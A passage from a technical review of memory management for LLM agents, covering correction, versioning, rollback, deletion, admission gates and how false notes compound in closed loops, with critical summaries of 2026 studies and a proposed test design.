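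*MemoRepair* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what to do after withdrawal. The system first takes out of use every entry that depends on the failed fact. It then rebuilds some of them from information that is still valid, tests the new versions, and puts those that pass back into use. The agent therefore can't act on a half-repaired set of notes.

Rebuilding every withdrawn entry may not be worthwhile, so MemoRepair chooses the set with the highest total value minus weighted repair cost. It can rebuild an entry only if it also rebuilds the withdrawn entries that entry depends on. Suppose a summary has a value of 1 and a repair cost of 4, a plan that depends on the summary has a value of 5 and a repair cost of 2, and each unit of cost counts as 0.3. The summary alone is worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, but the plan is worth 5 − 0.6 = 4.4. Repairing both gives 4.2, so the summary is worth rebuilding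 because it allows the plan to be rebuilt. Zhao and colleagues show that minimum cut, a standard graph algorithm, finds the best set exactly.

Across two benchmarks, this choice recovered 91% to 94% of the entries that a full repair would have recovered, using 57% to 76% of the resources. Most withdrawn entries still didn't return to use; 5% to 45% of the candidates for repair did, depending on the benchmark and the kind of failure.

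MemoRepair left no invalid entries in use, while six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of them in use. But MemoRepair's result assumes that no links are missing. With 1% of the links removed at random, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed in use, and with 5% removed, 61.8% did. The formula for broken chains gives nearly the same figures for chains about 19 links long. An agent that builds notes on earlier notes for weeks could plausibly create chains that long, and withdrawal would then work only if almost no links were missing.

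## How to correct, version and delete entries

Dependency links help the harness find conclusions that have lost their support. The wrong entry also needs correcting, and the method of correction affects what later sessions read and whether anyone can work out what happened.

Suppose that on day 4 a supplier emails a price of $1.20 a can for cola, and the agent records it as $1.02. On day 6 the agent orders 100 cans and expects to pay $102. On day 9 it receives an invoice for $120, rereads the email and finds its mistake.

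### Four ways to correct a price

| Method | What the agent sees on day 10 | What an investigator can recover | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append a correction and leave the old entry alone | $1.02, $1.20 or both, depending on the search | Both prices and the time of each entry | The search returns only the old price, or the model picks it |
| Overwrite the entry | $1.20 | Only $1.20, unless the store keeps old versions | Nobody can explain why the agent expected to pay $102, and a mistaken correction destroys the right price |
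| Mark the entry as replaced and link it to a new one | $1.20 | Both prices, their times and the reason for the change | The search ignores the mark |
| Delete the entry | No price, unless the agent writes a new entry | Nothing from the store, though the raw log may help | The agent guesses, or picks up $1.02 again from an old summary |

For most factual errors, it is best to mark the entry as replaced, which keeps the evidence without showing the agent two conflicting values. Deletion is better for content that nobody should be able to read again, such as a leaked password.

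A correction should also record whether the old price was always wrong or became outdated. If the supplier had raised the price on day 9, $1.02 would still be correct for days 4 to 8, but here it was never correct. A memory that only gives the old fact an end date, as Graphiti does with contradicted facts, would show that cola cost $1.02 until day 9. An agent that later compared suppliers would see an 18% price rise that never happened.

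### What repeated rewriting does to a memory

Some memory systems have a model rewrite existing entries whenever the agent learns something new. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. They chose 19 that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, then gave the model the correct solutions one puzzle at a time and had it update a store of general lessons after each.

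After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle. (The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but in the experiments it is roughly the success rate.) In ten runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% with it.

To find out which part of the updating did the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could see or change:

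| How the model updated its lessons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with the earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

The model seems to have done more harm by building on its own earlier lessons than by editing them. Forbidding it to rewrite lessons in place gained 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20. These figures don't support the paper's claim that rewriting in place is the most damaging single step.

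Stronger models had the same problem when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so memory still helped it. Part of each decline is expected because a peak is the best of several noisy results.

These memories held lessons about how to solve problems. A model can copy a price more easily than a lesson, so the figures probably overstate the risk for simple facts. Still, a harness can avoid much of the risk by keeping the raw log and having the model write each new summary from the log instead of from the previous summary.

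### Which entries to prune

Deleting entries helped in the puzzle experiment, and a single bad entry can do a lot of harm. In a simulated online shop, Zhang and colleagues found a stored routine that led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now". Deleting that routine raised the agent's success rate.

An agent usually has to find such entries without a researcher's help. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested a way to do this with three agents that store past tasks and their solutions as examples. One agent answered questions about medical records, one planned a car's path, and one identified network attacks. The agents tended to copy the solution of a similar past task, including its mistakes.

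In the test, the harness deleted an example if the agent had used it several times and the results were poor on average. A judge decided which results were poor and which new examples to store. One of the two judges tested was a language model, and the other compared each solution with the correct answer.

| What the memory contained | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
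| The starting examples only | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every new task added | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks approved by the model | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, with deletion | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Tasks that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with deletion | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Deletion improved all three agents with the accurate judge, but it made two of them worse with the model as judge, apparently because the model sometimes misjudged good examples and removed them. The last row shows what is possible with a nearly perfect judge, but a real agent seldom has the correct answers to compare against. All the agents in the table used GPT-4o mini, and a stronger model might judge better.

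Xiong and colleagues also deleted examples that the agent had rarely used. With the accurate judge, this cut the medical agent's store from 784 examples to 248 and hardly changed its accuracy (42.7% before, 42.9% after). But rare use is a poor reason to delete a fact. An agent may need a supplier's account number only once a month, and it can't work the number out from other entries. Still, a store that never deletes anything keeps its false entries, which limits how accurate it can become.

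### Snapshots and rollback

A snapshot is a saved copy of the whole memory at one moment, and a rollback replaces the current memory with an earlier snapshot. A rollback is useful when many entries have become wrong at once, for example after a faulty tool has returned bad prices for a day.

The first task is to find the last version before the error. If the agent has identified the wrong entry, the harness can look up when that entry was written and take the version just before. If the agent has found only that its cost forecasts have been too low, the harness can test the version halfway through the history, then keep halving the remaining range. With 1,000 versions, this takes about ten tests. This search works only if the error stayed in memory once it appeared and the harness has a test that detects it, such as comparing stored prices with the suppliers' emails.

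Restoring an earlier version also removes correct entries. If the agent writes 40 entries a day, going back on day 9 to the version before the wrong price removes about 200 entries, perhaps four of which were wrong. One of them records the order from day 6, so the agent might order the cola again. To prevent this, the harness can add back the later entries that don't depend on the price, but it needs reliable dependency links to identify them.

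The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability among the memory systems it covers. It distinguishes reverting a stored fact from undoing an effect outside the agent, such as a payment, and describes the second as even rarer. For example, restoring the agent's memory to its day 4 state wouldn't cancel the order for 100 cans.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot after every write. A user can ask in ordinary language to go back to before some event, and the system searches short descriptions of past changes for the right version. In principle, snapshots this frequent need a lot of space. If each write adds one entry and every snapshot is a full copy, n writes leave n(n + 1)/2 stored copies of entries, or 500,500 after 1,000 writes.

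ChronoMem usually chose the wrong version. It picked the right one 20.5% of the time on conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark, compared with 12.0% for the best simpler search. On a second benchmark, its accuracy was 33.4% in the paper's table but 39.4% in the text.

Even so, rollback improved the answers. Su and colleagues fed each conversation to the system in full, asked it to return to an earlier state, and then asked questions about that state. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the score for word overlap with the correct answers was 36.1% after a rollback, 28.9% when the model searched the unrestored memory, and 2.3% when it was only told to ignore later events. Restoring a version close to the right one often did no harm, probably because neighboring versions differ little.

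Restoring a version one step too late would leave the error in the cola price. ChronoMem also discards all versions after the restored one, so a wrong choice may be hard to reverse. A safer harness would show the user the chosen version before restoring it and keep the later ones.

### What the laboratories offered in 2026

Anthropic and Google both sell agent memory that keeps old versions. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes stores of text files that an agent reads and edits with its ordinary file tools. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes a store in which a model extracts facts from conversations and merges them with those already stored.

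| | Anthropic's memory stores | Google's Memory Bank |
|---|---|---|
| What has versions | Each file, up to 100 kB | Each stored fact |
| How to roll back | Fetch the old text and write it back | A rollback command that names the revision |
| How long versions last | 30 days, and longer for the most recent ones | 365 days by default; the developer can change this |
| After the entry is deleted | Versions remain | Versions are accessible for up to 48 hours |
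| How to trace a change | The user, API key, service account or session that made it | Optional labels, such as the ID of the data source |
| Removing content from history | A redaction command for past versions | No separate command described |

Neither guide describes a command for rolling back the whole store at once. A developer would have to restore the entries one by one.

Rolling back a single entry helps only if an earlier version was correct. The cola price was wrong in its first version, so the agent has to take the correct price from the email. If the price is in a file with 50 others, restoring an old version of the file would also undo later corrections to the other prices. Anthropic recommends many small files, which would limit this problem.

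Google's versions also store what the model extracted from the source before merging it with older information. An investigator can see whether $1.02 came from a misread email or a bad merge. If a source proves unreliable, the developer can use the labels to find every revision that came from it.

Anthropic offers a form of consolidation that writes its results to a new store and leaves the original unchanged. The developer can then compare the two stores and go back to the original, which fits the evidence from the puzzle experiment. Anthropic also lets a developer specify that an edit should go through only if the file hasn't changed since it was last read, so that a correction doesn't erase what another session has just written.

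Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* presents rollback and the audit log as ways for developers to keep control. It also quotes a customer who reports 97% fewer first-pass errors, but that figure reflects the effect of having memory at all, not of rollback. Su and colleagues note that cloud services with version histories have published no evaluation of how those histories affect an agent's behavior.

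Agent frameworks offer more limited ways to undo changes. According to Su and colleagues, Google's open-source Agent Development Kit can rewind a session, but this doesn't restore information stored for the user or the application as a whole. OpenAI's Agents SDK can remove the latest items from a conversation's history.

### Deleting, resetting and repairing compared

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, compared several ways to recover after an agent has acted on a faulty entry. They planted faults in 150 cases from shopping, travel and customer support, and gave each method the identities of the faulty entries. They checked whether the agent gave the right answer after the repair. If it did, they asked again in a fresh session with the repaired memory.

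| Repair | Right after the repair | Of those, wrong when asked again | Right both times | Sound entries kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every entry the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Delete the faulty entries and redo the affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
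| Delete the faulty entries and redo every repeatable step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

The "right both times" column, calculated from the published rates, changes the ranking. Wang and colleagues emphasize that their own method, redoing only the affected steps, gave the most right answers after the repair. When the second question is also counted, letting a model decide did slightly better than their method, and redoing every step did best but used about four times the resources of their method. The second answer matters more for an agent that will use its memory for weeks.

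Stale entries caused failures again in 78.1% of the cases that the targeted repair had first fixed. Clearing the memory worked poorly from the start because the agent also lost correct information it needed.

The test shows little about cleaning up notes derived from a bad entry. The targeted method removed none of the 143 such notes in the main test, in 141 cases because the note had other support. Its rule is lenient and keeps a note that has one sound source, even if that source supports only part of it. All the main results come from single runs with GPT-4o, an old model. A real agent would also have to find the faulty entries itself before correcting them.

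### What a full deletion has to reach

By the time the agent deletes "Cola costs $1.02 a can", the price may have spread to several other places:

| Where the price remains | Why deleting the entry doesn't remove it | What the harness has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | A model has put it in new words, such as "cola costs about a dollar" | Write the summary again from the remaining sources |
| The search index | The index has its own copy as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text | Remove the embedding and any text stored with it |
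| Plans | "Sell cola at $1.25" rests on the price without mentioning it | Follow the dependency links and redo the calculation |
| Old versions and snapshots | Their purpose is to survive later changes | Redact them or let them expire |
| The raw log | It holds the agent's own messages about the price | Redact those passages |
| Backups, exports and other agents' memories | The harness may not control them | Keep a list of where copies went |

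With a selling price of $1.25, the agent thinks it earns 23 cents a can when it really earns five.

The search index can also lag behind the store. ChronoMem restores its local memory before trying to update any external index, so a search may temporarily return content that the rollback has removed. Google's merged facts may also keep details from a conversation that the developer has deleted, because one fact can combine several conversations.

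The order of deletion also matters. If a model condenses the raw log every night, it could write the $1.02 back into memory by the next morning. The harness should pause such jobs until it has cleaned the log and the summaries.

Deletion from every location is mainly for secrets and personal data. For a wrong price, it is usually enough to correct the summaries, the index and the plans. The log should stay unchanged so that someone can investigate the mistake.

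The agent might also have copied a sales representative's name and mobile number from the supplier's email into its notes. Under Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the representative can have personal data erased without undue delay on certain grounds, for example when the company no longer needs the data for the purpose it was collected for. Exceptions include data that the company needs to meet a legal obligation or to defend a legal claim. The company may therefore have to keep an invoice with the representative's name on it, but that wouldn't justify keeping the mobile number in the agent's notes.

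An audit trail can often work without the erased content. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, redacting a version removes its text, file path, size and hash (a short code computed from the text), but keeps the time of the change and who made it. Removing the hash is sensible, because someone could otherwise recover an erased phone number by hashing every possible number and looking for a match. If a person made the change, the record still contains their user ID, which can itself be personal data.

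## Whether the remedies stop errors from compounding

Most experiments so far give a model a prepared memory and score one decision. They can show that a label or a correction helps with that decision, but not whether a mistake spreads, because the model's outputs are never fed back to it. In a closed loop, the harness stores the agent's outputs and later feeds them back as inputs, so each answer changes the evidence for the next. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

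Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such a loop in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. In two of their runs, the model Gemma 3 27B started with nine out of ten notes false, and seven of the first eight notes it read were false. It then gave the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. After 150 steps, 7% of the notes were false in the run that began with the true answer, and 99% in the other. A test of only one decision would have recorded the right and wrong answers but missed how far the runs later diverged.

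### Ten notes and 150 answers

Each run uses one invented fact, such as a revenue of 68.91 million for a company called Baldrix Holdings, and a false version that differs by one digit. Because the company doesn't exist, the model can't know the answer from its training and has to rely on the notes.

The store starts with ten notes, either one or nine of which are false. At each step, the harness draws eight notes at random, asks the model the question, and adds the answer to the store as a new note. The harness never removes notes, so the store has 160 after 150 steps. The prompt doesn't warn the model about errors.

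Chen and colleagues first ran five open models of 8 to 27 billion parameters on three invented topics each. All 15 runs started with nine false notes. Eight ended with at most 31% false notes, and the other seven ended with more than 51%. Chen and colleagues then repeated the test on 44 new topics. Of the 220 new runs, 39 ended with at most 31% false notes, 173 with more than 51%, and eight in between.

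The average false share in the larger test was 79%, but only 18 of the 220 runs came within ten points of that figure. A more useful measure is the false-majority rate, the proportion of runs that end with more than half of their notes false.

### Why runs end mostly true or mostly false

The copy function, which Chen and colleagues write as γ(φ), is the probability that the model gives a false answer when a share φ of the notes it has retrieved is false. They measured it by counting the answers during the runs. The table shows the results for three of the models on the 44 topics.

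| False notes among the eight | Gemma 3 27B | Granite 4.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% | Too few cases |
| 2 | 5% | 13% | 31% |
| 3 | 3% | 23% | 42% |
| 4 | 3% | 27% | 54% |
| 5 | 4% | 40% | 68% |
| 6 | 10% | 59% | 88% |
| 7 | 93% | 86% | 90% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the store has n notes, a share f of them are false, and the next answer is false with probability p. After that answer, the expected number of false notes is nf + p, out of n + 1. The expected false share therefore changes by:

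(p − f)/(n + 1)

The share of false entries in the store tends to rise when the fraction of the model's new entries that are false is higher than that share, and to fall when it is lower. Each new answer also changes the share less as the store grows.

Gemma's copy function shows how quickly two runs can part. At the start, there is an 80% chance that the only true note is among the eight retrieved. Gemma then still writes a falsehood 93% of the time, and it always does so when all eight notes are false. The chance that its first answer is false is therefore 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 1, or 94%. The same calculation gives the chances after one or two answers:

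| What has happened so far | False notes in the store | Chance that the next answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 of 10 | 94% |
| One false answer | 10 of 11 | 95% |
| One true answer | 9 of 11 | 51% |
| Two true answers | 9 of 12 | 28% |

A lucky true answer makes further true answers much more likely, while a false one leaves the store as it was. This fits the first 15 runs. In 12 of them, the outcome was correctly predicted by whether the false share was above or below its starting value after two steps, and waiting until step 30 didn't improve the prediction. Chen and colleagues say they can't fully explain why the outcome is settled so early.

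The split depends on copying that increases as the share of false notes grows. Chen and colleagues also simulated a writer that gave the false answer 30% of the time, whatever it retrieved. Of the 300 simulated runs, 113 ended with between 35% and 50% false notes, but none of the first 15 real runs ended in that range.

They then tested how well the copy function alone predicts the outcome by simulating the loop with the function in place of the model. With the function measured on three topics, the simulation gave Gemma a false-majority rate of 9%, compared with 68% in the 44-topic runs. With the function measured on all 44 topics, the simulation gave 61%. When they measured the function on half of the topics and predicted the other half, the errors averaged seven or eight points across the five models. A developer who wanted to predict outcomes this way would therefore need to measure the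 function on many topics.

A badly contaminated store still contains the truth, because nothing is removed from it. In stores where 90% of the notes were false, the models gave the right answer 13% to 23% of the time on one attempt. When they answered eight times, each from a fresh random draw of notes, at least one answer was right in 63% to 75% of cases. A harness could therefore query an authoritative source when repeated answers disagree. This check would seldom detect the problem in a store with 159 false notes and one true one, because the model would hardly ever retrieve the true note.

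### The same true notes, early or late

A grounded write is an entry whose content comes from an authoritative source rather than the agent's memory, such as a stock count that the harness copies from the storage system. Chen and colleagues added 5, 15 or 45 grounded writes to runs that began with nine false notes. They placed the writes at the start, at even intervals, or at the end. The table gives the false-majority rates, each from 15 runs.

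| Grounded writes | Early | Spread out | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 45 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

With no grounded writes, the rate was 0.47. Forty-five late grounded writes left it unchanged, while five early ones more than halved it. In all five models, placing 15 grounded writes early worked at least as well as spreading them out, which worked at least as well as placing them late.

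The advantage isn't a matter of counting. In a simplified version with 150 writes in total, 15 true and 135 false, the order doesn't affect the final share at all:

| Order | False notes just after the 15 true writes | False notes at the end |
|---|---|---|
| True writes first | 9 of 25 (36%) | 144 of 160 (90%) |
| True writes last | 144 of 160 (90%) | 144 of 160 (90%) |

Early writes help because the agent usually doesn't go on to write 135 falsehoods. When 9 of 25 notes (36%) are false, the next answer has a 4% chance of being false under Gemma's copy function and a 20% chance under Granite's. Both are below 36%, so the false share should keep falling. When 144 of 160 notes (90%) are false, the chances are about 80% and 86%, so the share should still fall, but slowly, and the run is nearly over by then.

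Whether a check counts as early probably depends on how many notes the agent already has about the fact, not on how long the agent has been running. If an agent starts buying from a new supplier on day 200, its memory has few notes about that supplier's prices, so a check that week should have the same advantage as a check on day 1. Chen and colleagues tested only one fact per memory store, so their results can't confirm this.

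Late checks should also help more in a memory that allows corrections, though this combination still needs to be tested. In this experiment, the false notes stay in memory when a true one is added. If the harness could mark 144 wrong counts as replaced after a late stock query, the next model call would read only the new count.

The size of the benefit is much less certain than the order. Before the test, Chen and colleagues set a target that 15 early writes should lower the false-majority rate by at least 0.33, but it fell by only 0.27. The difference between rates of 0.33 and 0.40 also amounts to a single run. When someone accidentally repeated the whole test with identical settings, two of the three rates for 15 writes changed by that much.

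Early grounding still helped in a larger test with 45 grounded writes and the 44 new topics, but far from reliably. The three timings ranked in the same order, with smaller differences. Grounded writes lower the highest false share a store can reach, so Chen and colleagues measured each run's final false share as a percentage of that maximum. The average was 59% with early writes, 67% with spread-out writes and 77% with late writes. For runs on the same topics with no grounded writes, the published average works out at about 80%.

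### What the copy function leaves out

Some results are hard to reconcile with the copy function. When Gemma starts with one false note out of ten, it retrieves that note 80% of the time and repeats the falsehood in about 3% of those cases, so its first answer should be false in about 2% of runs. A store that starts this way should almost never end with a false majority, but in the experiment 10 of 20 such runs did.

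The runs with 45 early grounded writes have a similar problem. After those writes, only about one note in six was false. All five models ended with mostly true notes on five of the nine topics used at that stage, as the curve would predict, but with mostly false notes on the other four.

Something about the topic besides the share of false notes must therefore affect the answers. The models may respond differently to particular figures, or the software may generate or score some figures incorrectly. Either would weaken the claim that the copy function alone explains the loop. The comparison between early and late writes is safer because each schedule ran on the same topics, but an unexplained effect this large makes the exact rates hard to trust.

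Results with real facts look more like simple copying and much less alarming. Chen and colleagues ran Granite and Ministral 8B on the capitals of 36 real places, with another real capital as the false answer. Their published counts imply that about 5% of runs ended with a false majority when one note in ten was false at the start, and about 17% when nine were. When nine in ten starting notes about invented companies were false, the same two models ended with a false majority in 70% and 82% of runs.

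Knowledge from training explains part of the difference. When all eight notes were false, the models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the capitals they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. An agent's stock count is more like an invented figure, since a model can't have learned it in training. But even for capitals they didn't know, the models copied the notes less often than for invented companies, so tests with invented facts probably overstate the danger somewhat.

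### Source marks help only when they separate true from false

Labels greatly improved single decisions in earlier tests, where correct dates and sources pointed to the right note. Chen and colleagues marked each note's origin in the closed loop. They predicted that the marks would lower the false share in at least four of the five models when most notes in the store were false, but it fell in only two. The effect on copying also varied widely. The probability of a false answer fell from 0.80 to 0.22 in one case and rose from 0.31 to 0.58 in another. The wording of the mark may explain some of this variation, but the paper doesn't give it.

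They then controlled how well the marks matched the truth. The marks favored the true notes in one version and the false notes in another. In a third, the software scrambled the marks so that they carried no information. All five models ended with the fewest false notes when the marks favored the true notes, and the most when the marks favored the false ones.

With scrambled marks, the final false share averaged 0.86, well above the midpoint of 0.66 between the two informative versions, so the scrambled marks weren't neutral. Chen and colleagues suggest that even a useless mark requires a judgment about every note.

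They next proposed a general rule that the false share falls steadily as the marks match the truth more closely. To test it, they added two intermediate versions, one with marks that partly favored the truth and one with marks that partly favored the falsehood. The rule failed in all five models. Marks that partly favored the falsehood were wrong more often than right, yet they led to fewer false notes than scrambled marks, which were random. This failure does not overturn the narrower result that a mark can help if it is a good guide to which notes are true.

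In a closed loop, where every note is the agent's own conclusion, the label "inferred" is correct on all of them and doesn't help the model choose between them. Labels become informative when some notes come from outside, because the model can then prefer a fresh stock count to 20 repetitions of a guess. Grounded writes and source labels might therefore work better together than alone, but Chen and colleagues tested them separately.

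### Admitting only entries that agree with the store

A harness can also screen new entries to keep bad ones out. Chen and colleagues tested a simple gate that accepts an answer only if it matches the majority of the eight notes the model has just retrieved. In all five models, the gate did no harm when the store started mostly true but made things worse when it started mostly false. On seven further topics, three models started with mostly false notes. Without the gate, their notes ended up 73%, 75% and 93% false on average. With it, all three ended at 99.4%.

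That result follows from the starting mix. When nine of the ten notes are false, any eight include at least seven false ones, so the gate rejects every true answer and the store can never gain a second true note, however good the model is. For the same reason, a store with one false note in ten can never gain a second false one. The test therefore shows clearly what happens at these extremes but provides little evidence about stores with a more even mix.

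*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proposes a more careful gate. A model reads a proposed note together with the text it came from and rates from 0 to 1 how well the text supports the note. The model rates each note five times, and the gate admits the note if the average is at least 0.7. In the tests, half of the proposed notes were false.

| Test | False share of admitted notes | True notes admitted | False notes admitted |
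|---|---|---|---|
| Short artificial texts | 1.2% | 100% | 1% |
| Long conversations, from LoCoMo | 34.1% | 58% | 30% |
| Shorter conversations, from MSC | 36.7% | 93% | 54% |

The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how much still gets through in real conversations. In the long conversations, the gate also rejected more than 40% of the true notes. These two tests used only 50 and 41 pairs of true and false notes. Zhang and Li regard the results on artificial texts as an upper bound, partly because the same family of models wrote the texts and judged the notes.

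In both conversation tests, the gate searched the agent's memory for supporting evidence. The researchers had already put the correct facts there, so the results show what the gate can do when the memory contains the truth. Chen and colleagues tested a memory whose contents were mostly false. The two findings are compatible, and a developer considering such a gate should ask what it compares new notes with.

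Comparing a note with the raw log avoids the majority problem, because the check relies on the original email, however many old guesses the agent has stored. Like any check against the log, it would still miss a supplier's lie. The gate adds little delay. Five ratings took 264 to 363 milliseconds per note, and a version that reads the model's probability of answering "yes" took 23 to 28 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues' gate needs no model call.

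Other admission systems weigh several factors. According to Chen and colleagues, Guilin Zhang and colleagues' adaptive admission control, also from 2026, considers five: future usefulness, factual confidence, novelty, recency and the type of content. Zhang and Li argue that usefulness, novelty and recency can't detect errors. If someone graduated in 2012, a note giving the year as 2015 is just as new and relevant as the correct one. They are right about those three factors, but factual confidence could help detect errors, depending on how the system estimates it. Chen and colleagues don't claim that their result applies to this system, in which agreement is at most one factor among several.

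The better evidence for gates comes from tests that evaluate notes by their results. Xiong and colleagues' agents also worked in a closed loop, copying their own earlier solutions. Their medical records agent benefited most from a gate that used outside information about which solutions were right.

### Retrieval changes the outcome

All the tests of grounded writes, marks and the majority gate used notes drawn at random, but most memory products rank notes by how similar they are to the question. Chen and colleagues compared random selection with similarity ranking on ten topics, with results from two of the models.

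| How the harness chose eight notes | False-majority rate, starting with 1 false note in 10 | Starting with 9 false notes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| By similarity | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| By similarity, each value only once | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Ranking pushed each store toward its starting state. The question "What is the revenue of Baldrix Holdings?" is about equally similar to a note with the right figure and one with a single wrong digit, so ranking can't favor the correct one. Ranking also kept returning the same eight notes. In a preliminary check, the set was identical in all 59 pairs of consecutive steps, while random draws never repeated a set.

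The search method could weaken grounded writes, because a correct stock count has no effect if the search keeps returning eight older notes. The researchers also examined BM25, a common method that ranks texts by shared words, and found that all the notes about the company tied, so it returned the eight oldest. A harness that adds grounded writes should therefore make sure the search returns them, for example by always including the latest result from the authoritative source.

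Showing each value only once, to stop repeated guesses from looking like independent evidence, made mostly true stores much worse in this test. The model may have done worse because it lost the helpful majority too and saw one true and one false figure side by side. The harness also filled the remaining places with notes on other subjects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing duplicates. Still, it suggests that removing duplicates needs to be combined with some other sign of which value is right.

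An agent might also keep a running summary of its latest conclusion. Chen and colleagues tested a minimal version, in which the agent's previous answer replaced one retrieved note. When most of the stored notes were true, this helped or did no harm in four of the five models, though on one of the three topics this was true of only three models. When most of the notes were false, one model did worse and four showed no clear change. The previous answer was the agent's own, so it added no new evidence about the fact.

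### How much weight the experiment can bear

The rates from three topics are especially weak evidence. Runs on the same topic tend to end alike, so 15 runs provide less information than 15 independent ones. With nine false notes and no grounded writes, the false-majority rate was 0.47 on the first three topics and 0.79 on the next 44. For Gemma, it rose from none of three runs to 30 of 44. The results for 15 grounded writes might have looked quite different against a base rate of 0.79.

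Larger models can also fail. Starting from nine false notes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a false majority in all 20 of its runs, and GPT-4o in 14 of 20. Chen and colleagues had predicted a combined rate below 0.5. Neither model is current, and both were tested on the invented topics that produced the unexplained results, so these figures don't show how often newer agents would fail with real notes.

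The agents in the experiment also had no tools, so they couldn't query a record when the notes disagreed. Their grounded writes were always true, whereas real inventory records are often wrong. Nobody outside the team can recheck the scoring yet, because Chen and colleagues plan to release their code and data only after the paper is accepted.

### When new entries can replace old ones

*RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from an agent's past attempts at tasks. It keeps only four entries per task, two for successes and two for failures. In each pair, one entry holds the best established lesson and the other more recent evidence. New experience updates or replaces one of the four.

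The design responds to a problem with how agents credit memories for results. In *MemRL* (2026), an earlier system, the agent saves a summary of every attempt as a memory, with a score that estimates its usefulness. After each attempt, the system moves the score of every retrieved memory toward the result. If a useless note about emailing suppliers before noon is in the prompt during a successful restocking, its score rises too. Yang and colleagues call this the memory-reward trap. Trying more memories doesn't solve it, because extra attempts make the score more precise without showing whether the note contributed.

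Yang and colleagues also calculate how many entries would be wrong in the long run. Suppose that in each period a sound entry goes bad with probability c, and a bad entry is replaced by a sound one with probability r. If a share e of the entries are bad, the share going bad is (1 − e)c and the share being repaired is er. The two balance when:

e = c/(c + r)

With c = 0.02 and r = 0.08, a fifth of the entries are bad in the long run, or 0.8 of the four on average. If c is an upper limit and r a lower one, the formula gives the highest possible long-run share of bad entries. It gives no useful limit for Chen and colleagues' store, where a false note stays forever and r is therefore zero.

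The formula assumes limits on c and r but doesn't establish them for a real agent. In a closed loop, c may rise as the memory gets worse, because the agent bases new entries on bad ones. If c can reach 0.9 and r can fall to 0.1, the formula guarantees only that no more than 90% of entries will be wrong. Checks against authoritative sources can help by lowering c and raising r at the same time. With replacement, unlike in an append-only store, a bad new entry can overwrite the last correct one unless the harness keeps old versions.

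RoMeRL averaged 0.753 across three sets of tasks, 2.9 points above the best competing method that ran on all three. It also kept 84.4% less in memory and made 21.1% fewer model calls. It scored slightly below a rival (0.306 compared with 0.313) on one of the two measures for AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that span several apps. These scores show that a small, replaceable memory can work well, but they don't measure how many of its entries were false. Chen and colleagues say that no measurement yet covers both kinds of memory, and that most deployed stores fall between the two.

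## How to test the remedies on an agent and count their cost

The experiments so far don't show how source labels and reconciliation compare, or how well they work together, in an agent that keeps acting on its own notes. A team that runs an agent could test this by simulating the agent's work, planting known errors, comparing four versions of the memory, and scoring the agent's actions against a ground truth that the agent can't read.

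### A test with four versions

Suppose the simulated agent runs a vending machine for 30 days, and on day 5 the team plants one bad entry in its memory. Each kind of bad entry needs its own examples:

| Kind of error | Planted entry | Truth in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| False when written | Cola costs $1.02 a can | The supplier's email says $1.20 |
| Inferred, but stored as fact | 60 cans of cola are in storage | The delivery is a day late |
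| Stale | The supplier delivers on Tuesdays | It switched to Fridays on day 4 |
| Basis lost | Thursday's order will cover the weekend | The supplier has gone bankrupt |

The harness should label planted entries the way it labels real ones, including its usual mistakes. If the team gave every planted guess a correct "inferred" label, the test would measure an ideal labeling system instead of the team's own.

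Each planted error also needs a control run, in which the team edits the same entry without making it false. Without controls, the team would blame the planted error for failures that would have happened anyway. *MemDoctor* (2026), a study of agents that remember text and images, used such controls and found that distorted entries raised the failure rate by 43 points over harmless edits.

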